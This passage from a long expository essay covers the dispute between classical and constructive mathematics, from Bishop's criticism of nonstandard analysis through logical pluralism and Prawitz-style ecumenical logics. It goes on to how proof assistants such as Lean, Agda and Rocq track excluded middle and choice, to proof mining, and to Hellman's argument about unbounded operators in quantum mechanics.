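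Bishop's best-known quarrel was over nonstandard analysis, which Abraham Robinson introduced in 1961. It uses classical logic to extend the real numbers with infinitely small numbers (infinitesimals). In 1976 H. Jerome Keisler published a calculus textbook based on it, and Bishop (1977) reviewed the book in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. On the last page he accused Keisler of the "obfuscation and devitalization" of the ideas of calculus, and added that the book would confirm students' experience of mathematics as "an esoteric and meaningless exercise in technique".

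*Meaning in Classical Mathematics* (Katz and Katz, 2011) collects the replies. Keisler asked why the *Bulletin* had chosen a constructivist reviewer, and compared this to "choosing a teetotaller to sample wine". The editor, Paul Halmos, who had taught Bishop, answered in effect that reviewers could say what they thought. Martin Davis complained that Bishop had not told readers about the constructivist views behind his objections. The historian Joseph Dauben pointed to a 1976 field study in which students taught with infinitesimals interpreted calculus better than those taught in the usual way.

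Some of Bishop's defenders say that he was worried only about teaching. Katz and Katz think he was attacking classical mathematics as a whole. Their best evidence is that he used the phrase "debasement of meaning" for classical mathematics in 1973 and for the teaching of nonstandard analysis in a 1975 paper. They also claimed that he had slipped the later remark in at the proof stage. Katz, Katz and Sanders (2018) corrected that claim in *A Footnote to the Crisis in Contemporary Mathematics*, after finding the remark in a draft of the 1974 lecture behind the paper, though not in the recording of the lecture. The repeated phrase suggests that his philosophy shaped the review. But a classical teacher could also object to asking beginners to take unfamiliar axioms on trust, so Bishop may well have had both reasons.

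A mathematician could accept constructive logic without this hostility. Heyting, who was closer to Brouwer than Bishop was, praised nonstandard analysis in 1973 as "a standard model of important mathematical research", although Robinson's methods were thoroughly classical. Even Bishop was milder in the 1975 paper, conceding that perhaps Brouwer should not have called Hilbert's mathematics meaningless.

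The classical and constructive schools coexisted even though Bishop did not want them to. He wanted converts, so he avoided every assumption that a classical mathematician would reject, and as a result mathematicians who had no intention of converting could still use his theorems. A classical mathematician can use any theorem of BISH as it stands, but one of Bishop's followers can often use a classical theorem only in a form such as "LPO implies A". If constructivists became the majority, they would have to decide whether theorems of that form were worth funding. Bishop's preferences suggest that classical mathematicians might do worse under a constructive majority than constructivists have done under a classical one.

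## Whether the two sides disagree or use words differently

A follower of Bishop never has to contradict a classical mathematician, but he will not assert "P or not-P" for every P, a principle the classical mathematician finds trivially true. If they mean different things by "or" and "not", perhaps they don't disagree at all, and the dispute should end once each side says which meaning it is using. That will not settle the dispute if they disagree about what is true or about how people ought to reason.

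### Changing the subject

The American philosopher W.V.O. Quine held that people who reject a basic law of logic only change the subject, because the meaning of a word like "not" depends largely on the laws they accept for it. He wrote that when two logicians argue over such a law, "neither party knows what he is talking about" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism*).

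Constructive mathematicians read "A or B" as a claim to have a proof of A or a proof of B, which fits the view that the two sides use words differently. They can mean different things even by a sentence they both accept. Westerståhl's example, in *Proofs instead of Meaning Explanations*, is the statement that a certain huge number is either prime or not prime. Intuitionists accept it because a finite test can settle it, while classical mathematicians accept it as a trivial truth of logic. But Westerståhl also asks why the conflict has persisted if the two sides merely speak different languages.

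There is also a technical reason to doubt Quine. In the 1930s Gentzen devised rules for arguments with several alternative conclusions, at least one of which has to hold if the premises do. They give a very short proof of excluded middle:

1. From A, conclude A.
2. By the rule for "not", a premise can move to the other side if we negate it. So from no premises at all, conclude "A, not-A", read as two alternatives.
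3. By the rule for "or", join the alternatives into "A or not-A".

If we allow at most one conclusion at a time, we can't take the middle step, and we get intuitionistic logic without changing the rules for "or" and "not". Susan Haack made this point in 1974 about a slightly weaker relative of intuitionistic logic, and found it hard to see how the meaning of those words could explain the difference. A follower of Quine can answer that anyone who reads "A, not-A" as two alternatives has already used a classical "or".

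Hartry Field doubts that differences of meaning do much to settle whether two sides disagree. The physicists J.J. Thomson and Ernest Rutherford had such different theories that they arguably meant different things by "electron", but Rutherford still disagreed with Thomson.

### Carnap's tolerance

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, also thought that changing the logic changes the language, and he welcomed this. "In logic there are no morals", he wrote in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), meaning that anyone may build a language as they like, provided they state its rules clearly instead of offering philosophical arguments for it.

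Carnap held that the rules for using a word such as "or" determine its meaning, so they cannot be the wrong rules for that word. Philosophers usually start with the meaning and ask which rules are correct for it. For Carnap, the only remaining question was which language is more useful, and he left that to the people who use it. On this view, Brouwer and Hilbert should have published their rules and waited to see what mathematicians did with them. Heyting's axioms of 1930 had roughly that effect, though Heyting himself regretted it.

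Carnap's freedom needs some limit. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk" with two rules: from A we can conclude "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" we can conclude B. From 2 + 2 = 4 we get "2 + 2 = 4 tonk 0 = 1", and then 0 = 1. Each rule is harmless alone, but together they let us prove any statement.

A deeper complaint is that Carnap gives neither side what it wanted. Brouwer and Hilbert both thought there was something for a logic to be correct about. Roy Cook observes that Carnap's view is closer to denying this than to saying that several logics are correct.

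### Dummett's argument from use

The British philosopher Michael Dummett thought that classical mathematicians and intuitionists disagree about something real, namely what it takes to understand a sentence. He did not rely on Brouwer's mental constructions. His argument, which he developed mainly in the 1970s, goes roughly like this:

- People learn mathematical language from one another. Whatever they know when they understand a sentence must therefore be something they can show by how they use it.
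- They can show that they understand "this number is prime" by carrying out the test.
- Classical mathematicians also claim to know what it would be for a statement about infinitely many numbers to be true even if nobody could ever find out. Nothing they do could show this knowledge.
- They can show that they recognize a proof of the statement when someone presents one. So understanding the statement must consist in knowing what would count as a proof of it.

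This leads to interpreting "or" and "there exists" in terms of proof, and under that interpretation nobody is entitled to assert excluded middle for infinite collections in general.

Classical mathematicians can reply that they show what they mean by "or" whenever they use excluded middle. Dummett would answer that a practice can be faulty, and "tonk" shows that it can. But "tonk" leads to absurdities at once, whereas nobody has found one in classical arithmetic. In *What is Wrong with Classical Negation?*, Kürbis defends classical negation against three of Dummett's arguments without challenging any of his basic assumptions about meaning. In *Intuitionism and Logical Revision*, Murzi (2010) examines related arguments that start from the premise that every truth can be known. He finds that one of them supports a parallel argument whose conclusion intuitionists would dislike as much as anyone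 else.

Dummett called classical mathematics unintelligible, but he also said that intuitionistic theorems refute some classical laws. These claims seem incompatible, and Westerståhl wonders how a theorem can refute a meaningless statement.

### Where the conversation breaks down

In a 1989 essay, reprinted as *Never Say “Never”!* (2021), Geoffrey Hellman asked where exactly the two sides fail to communicate. He writes from the classical side. According to Westerståhl, one of Hellman's main claims is that intuitionists cannot state their own position clearly without using classical logic.

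An intuitionist might explain her doubts about excluded middle by saying that some statement P may never have a proof or a refutation. If her "never" is intuitionistic, then to say that P never has a proof is to claim a method for turning any proof of P into an absurdity, which is a refutation of P. So "P never has a proof and never has a refutation" amounts to "not-P and not-not-P", a contradiction. She seems to need the classical "never" to say what she meant. She could reply that "not yet" is enough. Anyone can check that nobody has so far proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, and that is reason enough for her not to assert that it is true or false.

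The word "if" raises a different problem. To prove "if P then Q", an intuitionist needs a method for turning any proof of P into a proof of Q. This requires more than the classical "if" in one respect, because she has to end with a proof of Q, but less in another, because she may start from a proof of P and not merely from P's being true. Dummett concluded that neither "if" is stronger than the other. Westerståhl describes a thought experiment in which a construction turns intuitionistic proofs of P into intuitionistic proofs of Q, P in fact has no intuitionistic proof, and classical mathematicians can prove both P and not-Q. Intuitionists would then have a theorem, "if P then Q", that is false on the classical reading.

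Brouwer's intuitionism contains theorems that are false in classical mathematics. One is "if every real number is either zero or not zero, then 0 = 1". His theorem that every function is continuous implies this statement, but classical mathematicians can prove the statement's premise and refute its conclusion. BISH has no such theorems, because every step of a BISH proof is classically valid. This is due to the principles Bishop chose, since the constructive meaning of "if" does not rule out such theorems by itself.

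Westerståhl finds that classical mathematicians can understand intuitionists more easily than the reverse. Classical mathematicians can follow the interpretation of each logical word in terms of proofs, and intuitionists mostly agree that they have understood it correctly. Intuitionists can interpret classical mathematics using the negative translation, but classical mathematicians may not accept that it captures what they mean. Intuitionists can also treat classical mathematics as the study of what follows from certain axioms, but number theorists want to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, not merely which axioms imply it.

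### Several correct logics

Beall and Restall (2005) look for the difference in the word "valid", and not in "or" or "not". They defend logical pluralism, the view that more than one logic is correct. They start with a definition that nearly every logician would accept:

An argument is valid if and only if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true.

They then say that the word "case" is unsettled, and that we can settle it in at least two equally acceptable ways:

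- A case may be a complete possible world, or a mathematical model of one, in which every statement is either true or false. This gives classical logic.
- A case may be a stage in the growth of knowledge. A statement is true at a stage if someone has established it by then, and its negation is true if no later stage could establish it. This gives intuitionistic logic.

Take the argument "not every number passes the check, so some number fails it". In a complete world, the conclusion is true whenever the premise is. But there can be a stage at which someone has refuted "every number passes" without having found a number that fails, and there the premise is true and the conclusion isn't. So the argument is valid in one sense and not in the other, and there is no further question which sense is the right one. Beall and Restall do not accept every way of settling "case". A consequence relation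 has to be necessary, has to depend on an argument's form, and has to bear on how people should reason. Their book's manifesto, which Pucella (2007), in *Alternative Logics*, quotes, counts classical, intuitionistic and relevant logic as genuine. (Relevant logicians require the premises to have some bearing on the conclusion.)

A critic can insist that "every case" should mean every case of every kind, so that an argument is really valid only if it is valid in all the logics. Every intuitionistically valid argument is also classically valid, so if these two logics were the only candidates, intuitionistic logic would be the correct one. Beall and Restall reply that there is no natural place to stop adding kinds of case, and that the only valid argument left might be "A, therefore A".

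Other pluralists let something else vary:

- Stewart Shapiro, who accepts the name "relativist", makes the correct logic depend on the branch of mathematics. Smooth infinitesimal analysis would be contradictory with classical logic, and mathematicians do serious work in it, so intuitionistic logic is correct there. Beall and Restall apply two logics to the same argument, but Shapiro usually needs only one at a time.
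- Priest (2024), in *Mathematical Pluralism*, holds that there are many pure mathematical structures, each with its own internal logic, and that all of them are equally legitimate. He is arguing against the idea that set theory is the final court of appeal for mathematics. This doesn't commit him to several correct logics for reasoning in general, and in earlier work he argued that there is only one.
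- Davies (2004), in *A Defence of Mathematical Pluralism*, starts from how mathematicians actually work, and sorts what he finds under background conventions, context, content and intuition. The choice of a logic looks most like a background convention.
- Bauer, in a post on his blog, Mathematics and Computation's *Am I a constructive mathematician?*, describes many worlds of mathematics. He calls himself a relativist because a mathematician's methods and language belong to one of the worlds too, so that nobody can survey all of them from outside.

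In the most minimal version, Hosack's *Deductive Pluralism* reads every theorem as the claim that a result follows from certain foundations. A computer can check such a claim, and mathematicians of every school can accept the outcome of the check. This would not answer Bishop's complaint about classical mathematics, since he wanted to know what the theorems meant.

A monist, who thinks that only one logic is correct, can accept much of this. He can say that intuitionistic logic is useful for smooth infinitesimal analysis without being its true logic. In *What is Logical Monism?*, Clarke-Doane doubts that monists and pluralists disagree about any fact. He goes through the ways in which "there is one true logic" could state a fact and finds none that would matter to metaphysics or method. The claim may instead express an attitude, such as approval or a plan to reason in a certain way.

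### Whether to believe the conclusion

If logic bears on how people should reason, pluralists face an awkward question. Suppose you learn that it would be absurd for every even number above 2 to be the sum of two primes. In classical logic, it follows that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, but this doesn't follow in intuitionistic logic. Should you believe that such a number exists?

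Stephen Read thinks it is clear that you should believe the conclusion, because you know that the premise is true and a correct logic guarantees that the conclusion is true if the premise is. Intuitionistic logic neither supports nor forbids the belief, so classical logic "trumps" it by settling the question. If Read is right, pluralism reduces to the view that the stronger logic is correct. This demand for guidance therefore favours the classical side, although the demand for truth in every kind of case favoured the intuitionists.

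According to Stei, the objection applies when four conditions hold: there are at least two correct logics, each holds for every subject matter, some argument is valid in one and invalid in another although its words mean the same in both, and logic bears on how people should reason. Anyone who wants to remain a pluralist has to give up at least one of these.

Gillian Russell and Christopher Blake-Turner deny that logic itself tells people what to believe. For them a logic describes which arguments preserve truth, and what people should believe depends on their goals and on other norms. Stei has argued that this doesn't solve the problem. It does seem to move the problem from logic to people's goals, since if you want to believe truths, and a classical argument preserves truth, you apparently have the same reason as before to draw the conclusion. Colin Caret answers that the meaning of "valid"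 shifts with the conversation, so only one standard applies at a time. That helps within a conversation, but it doesn't settle which conversation to have. Shapiro can deny that any logic holds for every subject, but he still has to explain what happens when an argument draws on two subjects with different logics.

In mathematics the problem seems less serious than it first appears. You can accept the conclusion in its classical sense, that it would be absurd for no such number to exist, and still admit that you have no idea where to look for one. You have then separated two conclusions and accepted the weaker. A question about what to do may not divide so easily, which is one reason some philosophers think moral discourse has to settle on one answer. Even in mathematics, though, anyone who separates the conclusions this way no longer uses the same words for both, and so gives up Stei's condition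 about shared words.

### Two negations that become one

If we are going to use different words, we might simply put both sets into one language. Let notᶜ be the classical "not" and notⁱ the intuitionistic one. Both sides accept two rules for their own word:

- From A and not-A together, an absurdity follows.
- If assuming A leads to an absurdity, one may conclude not-A.

Classical mathematicians also cancel double negations, inferring A from notᶜ-notᶜ-A. Suppose each side applies its rules to every sentence of the joint language, including those that contain the other side's words.

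1. Suppose notᶜ-A.
2. Assume A as well. By the classical rule, an absurdity follows.
3. So assuming A has led to an absurdity, and by the intuitionistic rule we may conclude notⁱ-A.

If we exchange the labels, the same steps lead from notⁱ-A to notᶜ-A. The two negations are therefore equivalent, so we can swap one for the other anywhere. From notⁱ-notⁱ-A we get notᶜ-notᶜ-A, and from that we get A, so a double intuitionistic "not" now cancels too. Intuitionists can already prove notⁱ-notⁱ-(P or notⁱ-P) for each P. Cancelling the double negation gives "P or notⁱ-P", with their own "or" and "not".

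Karl Popper discovered this collapse in 1948, and J.H. Harris made the general point in 1982. Neither side has to give up a rule, but when both sets of rules are combined in one language, the intuitionistic logic becomes classical. Classical mathematicians lose no theorems, while intuitionists lose the distinction they care about.

Ceragioli explains in *Which Ecumenical System for Classical and Intuitionistic Logics?* that Dummett distinguished two kinds of disagreement between logics. A disagreement is trivial if one language can contain all the logical words of both sides once they are labelled. Otherwise it is deep, and the two sides have irreconcilable theories of meaning. The collapse of the two negations looks like proof that classical and intuitionistic logic disagree deeply.

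### Prawitz's ecumenical logic

In 2015 the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz showed how the two sides can share a language after all, if they don't insist on two negations. He noted that classical mathematicians and intuitionists prove not-A directly in the same way, by deriving a contradiction from A. So he gave them a single "not", and also a single "and", "for every" and absurdity. He gave each side its own "or", "if" and "there exists". The intuitionistic versions have the usual rules. The classical ones have these:

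- Conclude "A orᶜ B" if assuming both not-A and not-B leads to an absurdity.
- Conclude "ifᶜ A then B" if assuming both A and not-B leads to an absurdity.
- Conclude "there isᶜ an x with A" if assuming that every x lacks A leads to an absurdity.

Excluded middle for the classical "or", A orᶜ not-A, has a one-line proof, because not-A and not-not-A contradict each other. An intuitionist can accept this, since it means only that the two alternatives can't both fail. The intuitionistic version, A orⁱ not-A, remains unprovable in general. Much of this is the negative translation in another form, except that Prawitz keeps both kinds of sentence side by side and labels them. The simplest statements need labels too, because classical mathematicians also cancel double negations in front of those.

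Prawitz claims that both sets of words can have "a peaceful coexistence" in one language, as quoted in a Stockholm University abstract for a seminar on the system. Logicians now call such systems ecumenical. In *Glivenko's theorems from an ecumenical perspective*, Pereira, Barroso-Nascimento and Pimentel (2026) take peaceful coexistence to mean that combining the two logics must not make the weaker one collapse into the stronger.

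Because of this separation, the classical "if" in Prawitz's system doesn't always obey modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude B from A and "if A then B". Let A be 1 + 1 = 2, and let B be "program k halts orⁱ it never halts". Not-B is contradictory by itself, so "ifᶜ A then B" is provable. If modus ponens held here, B would follow, and intuitionists would again have to accept excluded middle. *On an ecumenical natural deduction with stoup* (2022) proves that the rule does hold whenever the main logical word of B is classical. So a classical argument can establish a classical conclusion, but it can't establish an intuitionistic one without extra work.

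Victor Barroso-Nascimento's later system, ECI, labels whole statements instead of words. Every statement A has a classical version Aᶜ, which is equivalent to not-not-A. Suppose A implies B, but our proof of A uses classical reasoning and so establishes only Aᶜ. Then we may conclude Bᶜ but not B. The label spreads to everything that depends on the classical step, so a reader can see where classical reasoning entered and which conclusions it affected.

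The German mathematician Peter Krauss already had this aim when he devised the earliest such system in an unpublished manuscript of 1992, before anyone called these systems "ecumenical". According to *Ecumenical modal logic* (2020), he used it to rework some basic algebraic number theory and gave constructive proofs of familiar classical theorems, including Dirichlet's unit theorem. His system also had two versions of "and". The classical one behaves oddly, since "A andᶜ A" implies only not-not-A.

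Barroso-Nascimento, Waddington and Pimentel (2026), in *Connecting Base-Extension Semantics, Beth Semantics, and Ecumenical Logic*, partly address the worry that Prawitz lets intuitionists decide what classical words mean. Their account covers the part of his system without "for every" and "there exists", and it explains the classical and intuitionistic words directly, without translating one set into the other. It starts with a collection of accepted rules of inference and considers all the ways of adding rules without ever causing a contradiction. "A orᶜ B" holds if, along every such path, A or B eventually holds. The logician Evert Beth devised this condition for the intuitionistic "or". Requiring consistency makes it classical, and the paper connects this with Hilbert's idea that consistency is what mathematical truth requires. They also prove that the two negations have the same meaning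 as well as the same rules.

Ceragioli shows that the words can be divided differently from how Prawitz divides them. Ceragioli's system starts from classical logic and gives each side its own "not" and "if", but lets them share "or". It follows Gödel's idea of reading intuitionistic statements as classical statements about provability. "P orⁱ notⁱ-P" then becomes "P is provable, or it is provable that P is not provable", which a classical mathematician has no reason to believe. To prevent the collapse, he restricts the rule for notⁱ so that one may conclude notⁱ-A only if every other assumption in use is intuitionistic. The derivation above breaks this rule because it uses the assumption notᶜ-A, which is not intuitionistic.

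Modus ponens works for the classical "if" in Ceragioli's system, but the reasoning that connects the two vocabularies is classical there and intuitionistic in Prawitz's. By Dummett's test, both systems make the original disagreement trivial, but the dispute about excluded middle comes from different meanings of "or" in Prawitz's system and of "not" in Ceragioli's. Ceragioli admits that it is unclear what to make of the disagreement between the two systems.

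### Labels as well as goodwill

Stable coexistence requires the adherents of rival systems to use each other's results, which brings both vocabularies into one argument. Mathematicians who ignored each other would never run into the collapse, but those who cooperate need to keep track of which "or" or "not" they have used, even if everybody is tolerant. The intuitionists, who are the minority, have the most to lose from mistakes in this. Carnap's freedom to choose a language doesn't prevent the collapse, because two languages that work separately can behave like the two rules for "tonk" when combined.

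Dummett would object that labelling a word doesn't give it a meaning if it has none. Prawitz's rules meet this objection only if classical mathematicians agree that the rules capture what they mean, and many who believe in a mathematical reality independent of proofs would not agree. Beall and Restall could also object, because on their account the two sides mean the same thing by "or" and "not", and only "valid" needs a label.

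Bauer rejects labels for a different reason. A commenter on his blog suggested that mathematicians would be less upset if he called the unfamiliar interval from 0 to 1, in which some familiar theorems fail, a "pseudointerval". Bauer answered that both objects have an equal right to the name "the interval", and that he could keep both in mind without confusing them. But he also said that it makes little sense to treat objects from different worlds as the same, so he still distinguishes the intervals by the world each belongs to.

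Bishop's followers have the best case for doing without labels, because classical mathematicians can use their theorems as they stand. But when Bishop's followers borrow a classical theorem A in the form "LPO implies A", the added condition is also a label.

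## Shared tools, and whether applications force a choice

Proof assistants can attach such labels automatically. Lean's core logic does not include excluded middle. Its standard library adds three axioms, and the proof of excluded middle uses one of them, a form of the axiom of choice named `Classical.choice`. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms behind its proof, including those used by earlier theorems it relies on. Classical and constructive mathematicians can therefore share one system and one set of definitions, and check at any time whether a proof used excluded middle.

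One of the other two axioms makes equivalent propositions equal. The second lets users treat related objects as the same, as we do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. *Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean* (Brasca and Clemente, 2026) describes both as compatible with constructive logic.

### How choice brings in excluded middle

The full axiom of choice implies excluded middle, which may seem odd given that Bishop accepted countable choice. Radu Diaconescu published the argument in 1975, and Lean's library uses it to prove excluded middle.

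1. Let U be the set that contains 0, and also 1 if P is true. Let V be the set that contains 1, and also 0 if P is true.
2. Both sets have members, so by the axiom of choice there is a function that picks a member from each. Call its picks u and v.
3. If u is 1 or v is 0, then P is true, because 1 gets into U, and 0 into V, only if P is true.
4. Otherwise u is 0 and v is 1. Then P is false, because if P were true, U and V would be the same set, and the function would have picked the same member both times.

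We can check u and v to see which case we are in, so "P or not-P" holds. The last step works only if the function gives the same answer for the same set, however we describe it. Countable choice makes one selection for each whole number, and whole numbers have a standard notation, so two descriptions of the same number lead to the same selection.

### Which proofs in Mathlib use choice

Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, contains hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems. In *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) traced each of Mathlib's 471,260 declarations back through the earlier ones it relies on. The trace reached Classical.choice for 171,522 of them and not for the other 299,738.

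Many declarations are very small, so we can't conclude that nearly two-thirds of mathematics is constructive. Among 42,355 theorems whose proofs had at least two recorded steps, 74% depended on choice, and in measure theory 97% did.

The count doesn't show which theorems need choice, either. It depends on which proof somebody happened to put into the library, and a theorem counts as classical if its proof relies, even indirectly, on a single lemma that uses choice for convenience. To show that a theorem needs excluded middle, one has to derive a non-constructive principle from it, as constructive reverse mathematicians do, and this takes separate research for each theorem.

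There is indirect evidence that much of the dependence is accidental. Mendoza-Smith trained a small neural network to fill in missing steps in choice-free proofs, and used it to measure how unusual the classical proofs looked. Take one classical and one choice-free proof at random. If the classical one was two links away from Classical.choice, the measure rated it the stranger of the pair 85% of the time. At nine links or more, it did so 51% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. The distant proofs apparently consist of the same kinds of steps as constructive ones, and get their dependence on choice from something they cite. (The network saw only the name of each step. A version that read the whole text could still tell the distant proofs apart to some extent, perhaps because they were about different topics.)

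Mendoza-Smith also tested Lean's automatic search tool aesop on 251 theorems. It proved 10 of the 50 whose library proofs were choice-free, but only 3 of the other 201. With suggestions from a neural network, it proved 11 and 9. The gap may come from the tool's set of rules rather than from classical theorems being harder for machines. Aesop could not prove excluded middle itself until someone supplied it as a lemma.

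### Withholding choice from an AI prover

A more direct experiment is to remove the classical methods and see what happens. In *Ablation and the Meno*, Fan and DeDeo (2026) first sorted Lean's tactics, the commands for building proofs, by the axioms they can use. They found that 57% use no extra axioms, 29% may use the two milder ones, and 14% can bring in choice. To check the sorting, they ran the tactics on six small test theorems and printed the axioms used.

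They then gave three theorems from Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* to Meno, an AI prover built on Anthropic's Claude models, with and without the tactics that can bring in choice. The table gives the number of proofs they analysed.

| Theorem | All tactics | Without choice |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's paradox | 36 | 29 |
| A set has more subsets than members | 36 | 31 |
| The real numbers are complete | 25 | 26 |

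Fan and DeDeo compared the proofs by looking at the internal states of another AI model while it read them. Proofs found without choice often lay close to proofs found with it, while Tao's Lean proofs lay far from both. For these theorems, whether a human or an AI had written the proof made more difference than whether choice was available.

But the experiment was an easy test. The usual proofs of the first two theorems derive a contradiction from an assumption, a method constructivists accept. "Complete" here means that a sequence converges if its terms get arbitrarily close together, and Bishop proved a version of that too. A harder test would be the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence has a limit, which implies the limited principle of omniscience. Fan and DeDeo also say that they only made the classical routes more difficult, not impossible, so a proof found without the classical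 tactics still has to be checked with `#print axioms`.

### Removing choice from the library

Brasca and Clemente needed more than a label because they wanted to formalize smooth infinitesimal analysis in Lean. This kind of analysis uses quantities d for which d² = 0. Their theorems begin "if R is a number system with infinitesimals of this kind, then ...". Excluded middle lets one prove that no such R exists, which makes every theorem of this form trivially true, because anything follows from a false assumption. A proof that uses choice anywhere would therefore be useless for their purpose.

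They found that even writing the number 2 in a general number system depended on choice. To interpret "2" there, Lean looked up the fact that n + 1 is at least 2 for every nonzero whole number n, and the proof of that fact used an automatic tactic that brought in choice. The definition of addition for fractions also depended on choice.

Finding the source by hand was impractical, because the proof of one trivial lemma cites two others, which cite others in turn. With help from Claude, Brasca and Clemente wrote a script that draws the chains leading from a given declaration to the axiom. For the theorem that fractions obey the usual laws of arithmetic, changing seven simple proofs was enough. Sometimes they only had to split an "if and only if" into its two halves and prove each half with the same tactic. In the end they removed the dependence on choice from more than 16,000 declarations without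 changing any definitions.

One of the harder cases was a basic inequality about finite sums, whose proof uses choice to decide whether two of the labels on the terms are equal. Brasca and Clemente use only whole numbers as labels, and equality of whole numbers is decidable, so they proved their own version with decidability as an added condition. Putting that condition into Mathlib would mean adding it to many other theorems, where classical users would find it redundant. Bishop's followers have the same difficulty with their version of the least upper bound theorem.

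The work also needed a new axiom. The derivative at each point is the one slope that fits, but in Lean a proof that exactly one slope fits doesn't give you the slope itself. An "axiom of unique choice", which holds in every topos, lets you obtain the slope from that proof.

This supports the suspicion that much of Mathlib's dependence on choice is accidental, at least for fractions and finite sums. Brasca and Clemente expect that more advanced parts of the library will take much more work.

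### Agda and Rocq

Agda, a proof assistant from Gothenburg, is based on Martin-Löf's type theory. In Agda, a proof that some x has property A is normally a pair of an x and a proof that it has A, so one can always extract the x. Users who want excluded middle have to postulate it, and Agda's safe mode rejects postulates.

Rocq, whose developers called it Coq until 2025, is more like Lean. It allows impredicative definitions of propositions, users can import excluded middle from a library, and a command lists the assumptions behind a theorem. Both keep proofs apart from data, so a bare existence proof does not yield a program even if it uses no axioms. To get a program, the user has to ask for a pair, as in Agda. Lean and Rocq differ mainly in their users' habits. Much of Rocq's older library is constructive, and people who add excluded middle do so deliberately, while Mathlib's contributors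 use it routinely.

### Getting programs and numbers out of proofs

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, a constructive proof is an algorithmic procedure. Take Euclid's theorem that for every n there is a larger prime. The constructive proof multiplies the numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and takes the smallest factor above 1 of the result. This factor is prime, and it can't be n or less, because dividing by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. Read as a program, the proof turns 5 into 5 · 4 · 3 · 2 · 1 + 1 = 121 and returns 11. (The next prime after 5 is 7, but the theorem didn't ask for the next one.)

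Program extraction has produced software that people use. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote most of CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, inside Rocq, and proved that the programs it compiles behave as their source code requires. Rocq then extracted the compiler as a separate program. The correctness proof uses excluded middle in places, but this doesn't affect the extracted compiler, because extraction discards proofs.

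Classical proofs can contain hidden numerical information too. In the 1950s Georg Kreisel asked what else we learn about a theorem, besides its truth, from the fact that somebody proved it by restricted means. His idea grew into proof mining, which Kohlenbach (1998), in *Proof Interpretations*, introduces with several proofs that there are infinitely many primes. One of them goes like this:

1. Let p₁, ..., pⱼ be the first j primes, and suppose there are no others.
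2. Any whole number n from 1 to x is a square times a number m that no square above 1 divides. There are at most √x possibilities for the square.
3. Each of the j primes either divides m or does not, so there are at most 2^j possibilities for m.
4. So there are at most 2^j · √x numbers from 1 to x. But for large x this is less than x, which is a contradiction.

We get a bound by finding an x large enough to produce the contradiction. Any x with √x greater than 2^j works, so we can take x = 2^(2j) + 1, and there must be another prime no larger than that. After the first ten primes, which end with 29, this second proof guarantees a new prime by 1,048,577. Euclid's proof, if we multiply only the primes, guarantees one by 6,469,693,231. The next prime is 31, so both bounds are much larger than necessary, but the second proof gives the better one.

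Here anyone can find the bound by inspection. For harder proofs, Kohlenbach uses the negative translation together with Gödel's interpretation of intuitionistic arithmetic. So classical analysts who want a number from a classical proof use work that began as a study of intuitionism. They can then verify the number with an ordinary proof that doesn't mention logic.

Proof mining also recovers some computational content from proofs of statements beyond Π⁰₂. PA, unlike HA, proves that every program has a step s by which it halts if it ever does, though no algorithm can compute s for every program. But suppose a critic has a rule g that answers any proposed s by claiming that the program halts after step s but no later than step g(s). We can compute an s for which the critic is wrong by running the program for g(0) steps. If it hasn't halted, s = 0 works, because the critic claimed it would halt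 by then. If it has halted, s = g(0) works, because the program doesn't halt after that step. The s we compute depends on g, and we still have no general way to compute one that works for every g.

Some classical proofs contain very little of this kind. Kohlenbach repeats Friedman's example, a proof that e − π or e + π is irrational. If both were rational, their sum, 2e, would be rational, and so would e, but e is irrational. The proof doesn't show which of e − π and e + π is irrational, and in 1998 nobody knew.

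### Energy and other unbounded operators

Constructivists would find it harder to dismiss a successful physical theory that needed excluded middle than to dismiss an unfamiliar theorem as a matter of taste. Some philosophers argue that we should accept classical mathematics because science cannot do without it. Hellman applied this argument to quantum mechanics in *Constructive mathematics and quantum mechanics* (1993). In the summary of its 2021 reprint, he says it is probably no exaggeration to claim that the viability of a constructivist philosophy of mathematics is at stake.

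Physicists represent the state of a quantum system by a vector, usually in a space with infinitely many dimensions. They represent a measurable quantity, such as position or energy, by an operator that turns vectors into vectors. The spectral theorem then gives the probability that a measurement will land in a given range. Bishop proved a constructive version for bounded operators, which lengthen vectors by at most some fixed factor, but the operators for position, momentum and energy are usually unbounded.

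Hellman relied on a 1983 theorem by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics*, by Myrvold, states it precisely. Roughly, an unbounded operator that acts computably on each of the basic vectors that span the space still turns some computable vector into a non-computable one.

An example shows how this happens. Let T multiply the nth basic vector by n. Apart from a constant and the choice of units, this is the energy of an ideal spring in quantum mechanics. Run all computer programs side by side, and let kₙ be the number of the nth program to halt. Let u be the vector whose nth component is

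(1/n) · (1/2^kₙ).

We can compute u to any accuracy, because the factor 1/n makes the late components small. But T cancels that factor, so the nth component of Tu is 1/2^kₙ. The squared length of Tu is the sum of 1/4ᵏ over all programs k that halt. As with Specker's sequence, anyone who could compute this sum could tell which programs halt, so Tu isn't computable.

Hellman concluded that constructivists could not make sense of the operators that quantum mechanics uses, and that the spectral theorem for unbounded operators wasn't constructive under the existing definitions. The reviewer of his paper concluded instead that constructivists probably needed better definitions, since physicists can compute quantum-mechanical probabilities.

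Bridges (1995), in *Constructive mathematics and unbounded operators*, answered that Hellman's arguments were "seriously flawed" and that there was no evidence for his thesis. Constructivists usually treat a discontinuous function as defined only in certain places. On that approach, T applies to a vector only if we can compute the result, so it does not apply to u. Hellman replied that constructivists still could not recognise the operators that physicists do, and that any substitute would describe quantum phenomena less completely.

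Later work supports Bridges. Feng Ye gave a constructive proof of the spectral theorem for unbounded operators that meet a certain condition. In *Located Operators*, Spitters (2001) showed that the condition amounts to being able to compute the distance from any pair of vectors to the operator's graph, the set of all pairs of a vector and its image.

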